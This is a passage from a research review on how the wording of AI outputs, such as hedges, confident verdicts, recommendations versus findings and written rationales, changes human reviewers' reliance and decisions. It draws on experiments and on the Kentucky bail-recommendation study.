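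The description alone lowered acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and barely changed acceptance of right ones. People still rated the messages as sounding equally confident with and without it (about 86 out of 100). They could compare the description with the instruction, whereas a hedge only gave them a reason to be suspicious.

Whether a hedge improves decisions overall depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong. Suppose it lowers acceptance of wrong answers by *g* and acceptance of right answers by *l*, and a share *w* of the hedged answers are wrong. The hedge prevents more mistakes than it causes only if *wg* > (1 − *w*)*l*, or

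*w* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Hedges placed at random do more good than harm if the AI's error rate is above about 26% for first-person hedges or 43% for impersonal ones, based on the effects that Kim and colleagues estimated within each group. Their AI was wrong half the time, so even random hedges helped on balance.

Most systems that people use for review are wrong much less often. In the earlier example, a checker's "safe" labels were wrong about 12 times in 1,000. If first-person hedges had the same effects there, hedging all 1,000 labels would stop reviewers from accepting about one bad item and make them reject about 30 good ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad item did at least about 30 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This may well be true in medicine or aviation, or where a rejection only leads to a second look. For routine work, such a system would need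 to hedge only the labels that are likely to be wrong.

### Hedges in other languages

The same hedge can have different effects in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question appeared beside the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

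People were more likely to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. One proposed reason is that Japanese speakers hedge more routinely, so a hedge signals less doubt. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to state its certainty, it also hedged often in Japanese, with weak expressions making up 59% of its Japanese responses. French and German speakers responded to hedges much as they did in English.

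But reliance in Japanese was also higher for strongly worded replies (79%, compared with 66% in English). People may therefore have been more willing to rely on any reply that stated its certainty in Japanese, without hedges in particular having lost their effect.

Rathi and colleagues did not show participants the answers, so they could not measure separately how often people accepted right and wrong ones. They instead estimated the risk of people relying on wrong answers by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded replies by how often such replies were wrong on a separate exam. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). A developer who tested the model's wording only in English would underestimate the risk to Japanese users.

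### When certainty backfires

More certainty doesn't always produce more trust. Xu, Song and Lee, in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust, the most satisfaction and the best performance. That conflicts with the steady rise that Steyvers and colleagues found from "not sure" to "sure". But the two studies measured different things, and a person can believe that a boastful adviser is probably right and still dislike working with it. Xu and colleagues also had only about 26 people in each of their six groups.

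Commands can also provoke resistance. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel their freedom of choice is threatened try to restore it, for instance by doing the opposite of what they were told. He called this reactance. In *The Dominant Robot* (2010), Roubroeks, Ham and Midden had people program a washing machine while a robot gave advice in mild or forceful language. The forceful advice produced more reactance, and people tried more often to reassert their own choice.

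People's opinions of an AI's manner, however, are a poor guide to whether they will follow it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment by Ruijten in which a dominant system was less liked but more persuasive. It also cites a study of charitable giving in which an AI's personality changed how trustworthy and competent it seemed, but did not change donations.

Roos (2025) tested authoritative wording more directly in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, a master's thesis at Turku and Tilburg. Roos asked 163 people to make six everyday decisions, such as which laptop to buy. One group of 30 read "I recommend Laptop A", and another group of 32 read "You should choose Laptop A". In both cases, Laptop B was faster and €250 cheaper. Other groups received explanations or no AI advice. Roos found no direct effect of the type of advice on appropriate reliance.

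This result is weak evidence about whether authority matters. Given the group sizes and the spread of scores, a comparison of the two wordings would reliably detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points or more, which is larger than the 9-point gain in accuracy from first-person hedges in the medical study. Roos's main regression also treated the five groups as points on a scale from 1 to 5, so it did not compare these two wordings directly. In a later model with separate terms for the two groups, their results were almost equal. But the forceful version also gave reasons that the milder one lacked, so any effect of the command could have been mixed with an effect of the reasons.

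In a larger study, which varied an AI's style but not how certain it sounded, Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with the AI and rank them again. Matching the AI's style to the user's personality did not reliably change the rankings. Tailoring its arguments to the user's circumstances and values did, raising the share who reconsidered from 35% to 59%. The experiment shows that people can notice a change in an AI's manner without changing their decisions.

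### Outside the laboratory

In everyday use, the link between wording and checking looks weak. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 AI replies, and the user's next message after each, from two collections of real conversations. In about three-quarters of cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified these responses as accepting the reply, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the replies.

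The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when the reply contained words of uncertainty, after adjustment for topic, model and length. Where users would otherwise have checked 10 replies for every 70 they accepted, they would check 11. Words of confidence had no detectable association with checking, but the ratio of challenging to accepting was 8% higher when the reply contained them. One would expect a lower ratio if confident wording simply discouraged users from objecting.

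These are associations, so the wording may not be the cause. Models may hedge more on hard questions, which users would check anyway. The researchers also had no record of whether the replies were right, and they would have counted a user who looked something up without mentioning it before moving on as accepting the reply. In the medical study, a web search was one of the main responses to hedges. The real conversations therefore don't contradict the experiments, but they provide no evidence that a few uncertain words lead most users to check answers carefully.

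### From tone to a one-word verdict

A verdict such as "safe" sounds confident even without a word like "definitely". Ibrahim and colleagues note that people take plain statements as confident assertions, and Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain replies even more than on replies with explicit words of certainty. Changing "definitely safe" to "safe" would therefore probably not make reviewers more careful, so the useful comparison is between a plain verdict and a hedged one.

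The medical experiment comes close to that comparison, because its control answers opened with a one-word verdict ("Yes" or "No") and the hedges replaced that word. It gives fair reason to expect reviewers to accept a bare "safe" more often than "I'm not sure, but it seems safe", including when the item is bad. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because the participants answered eight questions with an AI that was wrong half the time, while a reviewer may see hundreds of correct labels between errors and may stop reading the wording.

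"Safe" and "approved" also imply that the checking is finished, which "yes" does not, and "approved" may suggest that the decision belongs to someone else. Experiments on tone don't test either effect, so they could understate how much such words influence people.

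## Does it matter whether the AI recommends an action or reports a finding?

A descriptive output reports a finding, such as "matches a known flaw pattern", and leaves the action open, while a prescriptive output recommends an action, such as "do not merge". "Approved" is much closer to a recommendation, because it implies that the reviewer should let the item through. In several experiments comparing the two forms, people usually followed recommendations more than findings, which helps when the advice is good and does harm when it is bad.

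### Command and status displays

The comparison goes back to aviation research. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches while ice built up on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses, and a pilot may have little time to tell which it is. Nine pilots had a status display that reported the icing, nine had a command display that showed how to respond, and nine had no aid.

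The status and command displays both helped pilots when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The groups were very small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Advice on crisis calls

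*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested the same distinction with AI advice. The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were instructed to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

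One group decided without AI. The others saw the output of a language model, GPT-2, which the researchers had trained in two versions. The biased version was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, and the unbiased version suggested it equally often whatever his race or religion. Some participants read "our model thinks you should call for police help", and others read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The instructions gave anyone who believed the flag a reason to call the police, so both messages pointed to the same action.

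The table gives the odds ratio for calling the police when the model suggested it, compared with when it did not. A ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no influence.

| | Biased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag | Unbiased model, recommendation | Unbiased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.82 | 0.87 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Non-experts | 3.82 | 0.99 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

For example, if a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to 55%. A ratio of 0.87 lowers it to 27%, but the biased flags could easily have had no effect.

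Without AI, participants showed no significant racial or religious bias. When the AI gave biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, among both clinicians and non-experts. For Muslim men, the odds were 1.5 times as high among clinicians and 1.7 times as high among non-experts. When the AI gave biased flags instead, none of these gaps was significant. The evidence that flags reduced the gap is stronger for religion than for race, where the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

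The flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model's advice. Among non-experts, its odds ratio fell from 2.87 to 1.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from no influence. These participants largely disregarded the flags from both models, so the flags protected them from bad advice much as switching the system off would have. They would also have lost most of the benefit of good advice.

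Clinicians may have been more selective. They still gave some weight to the unbiased model's flags (1.57) but not to the biased model's (0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, flags let clinicians use the better advice and ignore the worse, as a designer would want. But the difference between the two ratios is of only borderline statistical significance.

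Adam and colleagues measured influence and bias, not whether calling the police was the right decision. An "unbiased" model treated the groups alike but can still be wrong about who is dangerous. The experiment therefore doesn't measure over-reliance directly, although following a racially biased model is clearly a bad form of reliance.

When the model classified medical help as enough, the recommendation groups also read advice to send it, while the flag groups saw no flag. The recommendation ratios therefore compare two opposite pieces of advice, while the flag ratios compare a warning with no warning. Some of the difference in influence may come from this rather than from naming an action. Research on bail decisions suggests that recommendations also have more influence because they can shield the people who follow them from blame.

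### Better judgement or a different threshold

A new wording might make reviewers better at telling bad items from good ones, or it might only make them more likely to reject any item, good or bad. Either change would make them catch more bad items. Researchers can measure the two effects separately with signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology.

Suppose an engineer reviews software changes and blocks any that look suspicious enough. Flawed changes look more suspicious on average, but some good changes look worse than some flawed ones. The theory represents how suspicious each kind looks to her as a bell curve. Her sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Her threshold, *c*, is the level of suspicion at which she starts blocking, measured from midway between those centres.

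Researchers estimate both from two figures. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of flawed changes that she blocks, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound changes that she blocks. Then

*d'* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

*Z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *Z*(0.80) is 0.84 because 80% of the curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its centre. *Z*(0.50) is 0 and *Z*(0.20) is −0.84.

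If the engineer blocks 80% of flawed changes and 20% of sound ones, her sensitivity is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and her threshold is 0. Suppose the company then rewords the tool's output, and she starts blocking 88% of flawed changes and 31% of sound ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes blocked (*H*) | 80% | 88% |
| Sound changes blocked (*F*) | 20% | 31% |
| Sensitivity (*d'*) | 1.68 | 1.67 |
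| Threshold (*c*) | 0 | −0.34 |
| Errors in 100 flawed and 100 sound changes | 20 missed, 20 wrongly blocked | 12 missed, 31 wrongly blocked |

She catches more flaws because she now needs less evidence to block a change, as the negative threshold indicates, and not because she is better at recognising flaws. Her accuracy falls only slightly, from 80% to 78.5%, so a company that tracked only accuracy would miss this shift. The shift could matter a great deal, since a missed flaw may do far more harm than a needless delay.

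A "safe" label would probably shift her threshold the other way. She would want more evidence before blocking a change, so she would block fewer sound changes but let more flawed ones through. Her accuracy might again stay about the same.

### Recommendations and the evidence people require

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare recommendations with tools for examining the evidence. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The sets contained misleading words, so a theme could seem present when it was not. A control group had no AI, and three groups saw AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. The first saw only the recommendation, the second also saw an explanation with signs of the AI's uncertainty, and the third could explore alternative interpretations. A final group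 could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw recommendations had lower thresholds than the control group, so they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The plain recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and the one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold 0.09 lower than the control group's, which was not a significant difference.

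The shift was not necessarily harmful, although Benk and Miller describe it as a hidden bias. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with an estimated threshold of 1.16. The recommendations moved people towards a neutral threshold of 0, but not past it. For a person with a sensitivity of 1, a fall from 1.16 to 0.97 would mean accepting 32 of every 100 real themes instead of 25, and 7 of every 100 false ones instead of 5.

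Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Benk and Miller have in mind a forensic analyst matching evidence to suspects, where a false match could implicate an innocent person. A lower threshold could be welcome in software screening, where "yes" means a closer look at a possible flaw.

The experiment is also limited evidence for exploration tools, because the threshold in the exploration group was only 0.10 higher than in the group with plain recommendations, a difference that could be due to chance. People who explored the evidence took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds in the plain recommendation group.

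Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to these shifts as novices, but their experts were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle. These people were better at telling real themes from false ones, and their thresholds were no different from other people's. That doesn't establish that the recommendations shifted both groups by the same amount. The crisis-call experiment is better evidence about experts, because it tested working clinicians and found that they followed biased recommendations too, although their choice between police and medical help was not strictly clinical.

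### Recommendations under time pressure

A team treating a badly injured child has little time to turn a risk estimate into a decision. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 19 physicians what an AI display for such emergencies should contain, and 17 wanted it to name the recommended interventions. In later interviews, one physician objected to a "medium risk" label because it left open the question "is it recommended, or is it not?" Other physicians worried about what would happen when they disagreed with the AI.

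The researchers then tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers on 12 simulated cases drawn from real emergencies. Participants had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery, or other urgent treatment. The researchers analysed only the transfusion and brain surgery decisions. In three cases, participants had no AI. In another three, a display organised the patient's information as it came in and highlighted abnormal readings. In the remaining six, the same display added risk estimates and recommendations at the end, and a quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

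| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Doctors did clearly better with information and recommendations than with no AI. They did not do clearly better with information alone, but the difference between the two displays was not significant either. The experiment therefore supports giving doctors the full display rather than no AI, but it does not show whether the recommendations add anything to the information. Any advantage of the full display over information alone could also come partly from the risk estimates, which appeared only with the recommendations.

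The timing of the answers gives further reason to doubt that the recommendations caused most of the difference in accuracy. Many participants chose an answer while they were still hearing about the patient, before any recommendation had appeared. These early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone, even though the two displays had worked the same way up to that point. The 64% figure excludes a few wrong early answers that people changed after reading the recommendation, but these were too few to explain the whole gap, some of which may be due to chance.

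In about a third of the decisions, participants moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Participants changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and a right answer to a wrong one only twice after seeing an incorrect recommendation. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a recommendation arrives before the doctor has formed a view.

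### When the AI is better than the person

In the emergency cases, most people formed their own view first because the recommendation came late. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) required this in *Beyond Recommender*, where they had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, first alone and then with one of three kinds of AI assistance. A "recommender" named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. An "analyzer" highlighted the evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely, without choosing between them. A "devil's advocate" argued against whatever the person had chosen, even if the AI agreed with it.

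In a pilot test, people were correct about 80% of the time. The researchers therefore used one AI that was more accurate than most participants, at 90%, and one that was less accurate, at 65%, and told participants which accuracy to expect.

With the better AI, people were most accurate and under-relied least when it gave recommendations. With the weaker AI, the recommender led to more over-reliance than either alternative. Accuracy with this AI was highest when people used the analyzer, but the difference from the recommender was not statistically significant.

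The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance, but like a misplaced hedge, it led people to reject more correct answers, because it challenged them even when they and the AI were both right. People were also reluctant to keep using it.

These results suggest giving recommendations when the AI is better than the reviewer and evidence when the AI is worse. The experiment was small, with about 23 people in each of six groups. The better AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so its over-reliance scores are based on very few errors.

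Ma and colleagues propose, but did not test, that a system could switch between the two roles according to its confidence in each answer. This would depend on the system's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and the experiments on hedging show how much can go wrong when it is not. It would also require knowing how good the reviewer is at the same task, which may be harder to find out than the AI's accuracy.

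### Verdicts with and without reasons

Developers often add a written explanation so that reviewers can judge whether a recommendation is sound. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on real applications to MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. In the study, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 proposals for improving access to health care and decided which met the minimum standard for the next round. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only a pass-or-fail verdict from GPT-4, and some saw the verdict with a written rationale.

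Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, or when it recommended rejection on objective criteria, which concern facts a screener can check. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement and give screeners less to check a rationale against, they were 12 percentage points more likely to follow GPT-4 when it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

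More agreement did not mean better decisions. A later account of the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. Both groups with AI outperformed the group without it, but written rationales did not improve decision quality over bare verdicts. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the rationales may have led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

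*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in a newer version of the analysis, bare verdicts improved decisions compared with no AI, but verdicts with rationales did not. Screeners who read a rationale were especially likely to follow a wrong recommendation to reject, and less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was mistaken. The two versions disagree about whether verdicts with rationales are better than no AI, but verdicts with rationales did no better than bare verdicts in either version.

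Wright explains that the newer version counted a rejection as wrong if it conflicted with the decision of an independent expert panel. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, so if GPT-4's recommendations happened to match the panel's tastes, following them would count as an improvement even where both were wrong about a proposal's prospects.

An AI's explanation can make people rely more on its answer without helping them judge that answer, because the same model produces both. GPT-4 can argue as fluently for rejecting a good proposal as for rejecting a bad one, and its explanation may not reflect how it reached the verdict. The AI's descriptions did help in the puzzle game discussed earlier, where people could check them against an instruction, but screeners have no such standard for judging whether an idea is promising.

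Marusich and Dhooghe (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern in a large classification experiment. They compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations did not meaningfully change accuracy, however persuasive they were, but there was evidence that they increased reliance on the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

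The bare pass-or-fail verdicts in the MIT Solve experiment are the closest match in this research to a label such as "approved". They improved screening on average, so a one-word verdict is not always worse than leaving people to decide alone. But the AI had its strongest effect on rejections, where a mistake means that a funder misses an opportunity. The experiment provides much less evidence about how readily reviewers accept a wrong "approved", which for a software change would let a flaw go live.

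## Why does a recommendation change decisions when it adds no information?

A recommendation usually conveys something about what the AI found, so people who follow it may be responding to the finding rather than the recommendation. A change to bail procedure in Kentucky made it possible to separate the two effects, because judges could already hear an algorithm's risk rating before the state added a recommendation based on the same rating. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. The algorithm was a checklist, much simpler than modern AI, but no other study isolates the effect of a recommendation so well in real decisions.

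### Kentucky's bail recommendation

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decides within minutes whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail before trial. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers used the same 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, to rate the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They told the judge the risk level but not the score behind it. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

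A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and it recommended far more leniency than judges had shown. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges waived money bail in only 32% of cases. To match that practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. The cut-off of 14 was therefore a policy choice, much like the threshold behind a "safe" label.

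### Measuring the effect

One of Albright's two methods, differences-in-differences, compares how decisions changed for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, whose cases received the recommendation, with how they changed for high-risk defendants, whose cases did not. If judges had become more lenient for some unrelated reason, both groups should have benefited. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points relative to those for high-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about 50%. The same law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the mix of cases comparable.

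Most low-risk defendants have little in common with high-risk ones, so Albright also compared defendants close to the cut-off. This method, differences-in-discontinuities, measures how much the gap in lenient decisions between scores of 13 and 14 grew after the law. There was already a gap before the law because a score of 14 carried the label "high risk" and defendants just above the cut-off more often had felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap from the new one removes both influences, provided they stayed the same.

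| Boundary | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk, where the recommendation stops | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so the 6.2 points amount to an increase of nearly 40%.

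Before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the conversation, but afterwards they had to discuss it. Part of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges hearing the level for the first time.

Albright estimated how often this happened from the jump in judges' decisions at the boundary between low and moderate risk. Only the label changes there, so the jump shows how much judges respond to it. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. If judges responded equally strongly whenever they heard the label, they must have been using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

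At the upper boundary, the label's full effect could then be at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8). Newly mentioned labels could have added at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, which gives the final estimate of 30 to 40%. In a March 2024 version, Albright put the increase at 50%.

That range is too narrow because it is calculated as if the measured jumps were exact, even though the figures from before the law come from less than three months of cases.

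A simpler check supports the result. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of zero. Any judge would recognise them as low risk without an algorithm, yet the rate of lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### A cheaper mistake

Albright proposes that the recommendation made one kind of mistake less risky for the judge. When a released defendant commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have behaved well. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that the recommendation may shift some of the blame for a bad release to the legislature. This explanation requires only that judges expect the blame to shift, whether or not following the recommendation actually reduces it.

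A small calculation shows how this could change a decision. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will commit misconduct, *C* the cost to the judge of a bad release, and *D* the cost to the judge of a needless detention. The judge releases the defendant if

*p* × *C* < (1 − *p*) × *D*,

which means that *p* must be below *D* / (*C* + *D*).

With *C* = 10 and *D* = 2, the cut-off is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the recommendation reduces *C* to 6, the cut-off rises to 2/8, or 0.25. The judge would then release a defendant with a 20% chance of misconduct, who would have stayed in jail without the recommendation, although the judge has learned nothing new about that person. Defendants with a risk below 17% or above 25% get the same decision either way, so the overall effect depends on how many cases fall in between.

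*C* and *D* are losses to the judge, but a crime does the same harm to its victim whether or not the release followed a recommendation. Whether the new cut-off is better depends on how the judge's losses compared with the public's before the recommendation. If a bad release does three times as much harm as a needless detention, the new cut-off is right; if it does five times as much, the old one was.

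The same reasoning would apply to an engineer who sees "approved" beside a software change. If she expects part of the blame for a flaw to fall on the tool, she can accept a riskier change without believing it is any safer.

### When departing from advice is costly

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a closely related idea, that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it went against the recommendation. A recommendation to detain therefore raises *C*, and a recommendation to release raises *D*. In the bail example, raising *D* from 2 to 3.33 moves the cut-off to 0.25, as does reducing *C* to 6.

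Either change could explain the Kentucky figures. But a higher *D* is the less likely explanation, because a judge who needlessly detains someone against advice will rarely be found out. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that penalties for departing from advice are probably lopsided in this way.

The paper gives two reasons why people might be worse off for departing from a recommendation. One is institutional, since a doctor who ignores a recommended test may face a malpractice suit if the patient turns out to be ill. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If people treat the recommended action as their starting point, a worse result than that action would have produced feels like a loss, even if nobody else knows. If losses count double, a recommendation to detain raises *C* from 10 to 20 and lowers the cut-off from 0.17 to 0.09.

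When going against a recommendation has downsides for the person deciding, they follow it even when their own information gives them good reason not to. If that information is much better than the algorithm's, their decisions can be worse than with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore advise designers to give less often the recommendation that distorts decisions, and to withhold recommendations when the algorithm is least certain.

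In their main example, the judge and the algorithm each have one clue, a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will commit misconduct if the two add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention if its clue is above one half. Suppose wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing a defendant are normally equally bad, but one judge treats a wrongful release as three times as bad if the algorithm recommended detention. The shares of wrong decisions are then as follows.

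| What the algorithm provides | Judge with no extra cost for departing | Judge with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| "Release" or "detain" | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| "Release", "don't know" or "detain", a third of the time each | 8.3% | 9.0% |

Adding "don't know" as a third message helps both judges, because three messages can convey more information than two. It helps the second judge slightly more, by 5.0 points compared with 4.2, because she also avoids the extra penalty in the middle third of cases.

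McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a judge who sees a full risk score and reads a recommendation into it. Hiding scores close to the cut-off removes some useful information, but it can still improve her decisions by leaving her free to use her own judgement.

If the judge already has the score and agrees with the designer about how bad each kind of error is, McLaughlin and Spiess's model implies that an explicit recommendation can only make decisions worse. Kentucky's recommendation may not have been a mistake, because the state's legislature evidently thought its judges too strict. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that a pull towards the recommendation may improve decisions when the judge and the designer disagree.

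The advice comes from the model and has not been tested on people. It also depends on how people interpret a missing recommendation. An engineer whose tool usually prints "approved" or "do not merge" might take a blank as a warning or as a sign that the tool found nothing wrong.

### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

People's judgements tend to shift towards the first figure or suggestion they see, an effect called anchoring. Experiments with hypothetical cases have found anchoring in professional judges, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite evidence that people follow an algorithm more closely when they see its advice before forming a provisional view.

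The recommendation's effect on people with no criminal history was about as large, in percentage points, as its overall effect. Judges already knew that these people were low risk, which suggests that the recommendation did not work by lowering judges' estimates of risk. It could still have anchored the decision itself by making "no money bail" the first option that came to mind. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which officials' arithmetic errors made some recommendations too high or too low, and these errors affected the sentences judges gave. Anchoring could explain that result, but so could the protection judges get from following a guideline.

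Judges might also have followed the recommendation to save effort, although the easiest cases needed little thought and a judge could depart from the recommendation with a couple of words. Bail calls are short, and having to give even a brief reason may encourage people to accept the default. Giving a reason also makes the judge more answerable for the decision, so it is hard to separate saving effort from avoiding blame.

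Belief in the tool's authority is harder to rule out. Albright's test assumes that judges who knew a defendant's risk level could learn nothing more from the recommendation. But "moderate" means only that a defendant is riskier than some and less risky than others, so a judge told to release moderate-risk defendants might reasonably infer that few of them commit misconduct. The result for people with a score of zero weakens this explanation, because judges had little to learn about their risk. But it doesn't rule out that some judges complied simply because the recommendation came from the legislature and reflected what elected lawmakers wanted.

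Evidence from elections fits the idea that judges respond to the consequences of mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The comparison covered 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election.

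An election raises *C*, since a judge could lose the job over a bad release. But that would make judges stricter with risky defendants even without an algorithm. The study is therefore stronger evidence that judges respond to blame than that a recommendation protects them from it.

Experiments suggest that blame is only part of the explanation. In the crisis-call experiment described earlier, participants followed recommendations much more than flags, although the callers were fictitious and a mistake could not damage anyone's career. Green and Chen (2020) tested whether risk scores make people focus on reducing risk at the expense of other aims, by having 2,140 members of the public simulate two kinds of high-stakes government decision. McLaughlin and Spiess cite the experiment as evidence that this can happen. These participants had no voters to fear either, so something else must have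 changed their priorities.

The Kentucky study gives good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information about the case, but much weaker evidence about why. Albright suggests in the April 2025 abstract that recommendations reduce judges' liability, but refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website. The broader wording fits the evidence better because it also covers loss aversion, the effort of giving a reason and a wish to comply with the legislature.

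### How often judges overrule the algorithm

Judges often override recommendations. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that judges in one American city overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain between 2016 and 2020. In the election study, Angelova and colleagues report that 67% of defendants with a recommendation to detain were released before their case ended.

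Recommendations can influence judges even when judges often override them. In Kentucky, lenient decisions in cases where leniency was recommended rose from 31% to about 50%, though judges still rejected the recommendation about half the time. Researchers can't measure this influence from override rates alone, because they need to know what the same judges would have decided without the recommendation.

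Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that algorithmic tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The only randomised field trial they found covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's output followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly strict decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. They also cite research on a sentencing tool whose influence faded over time.

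The trial is evidence that the effect is not large everywhere, because a big shift in the judges' cut-off should have made one kind of error more common and the other rarer. Kentucky may have been different because its recommendation was much more lenient than existing practice, which left many decisions open to change. A label can do little to change the result when it agrees with what the reviewer would have done anyway.

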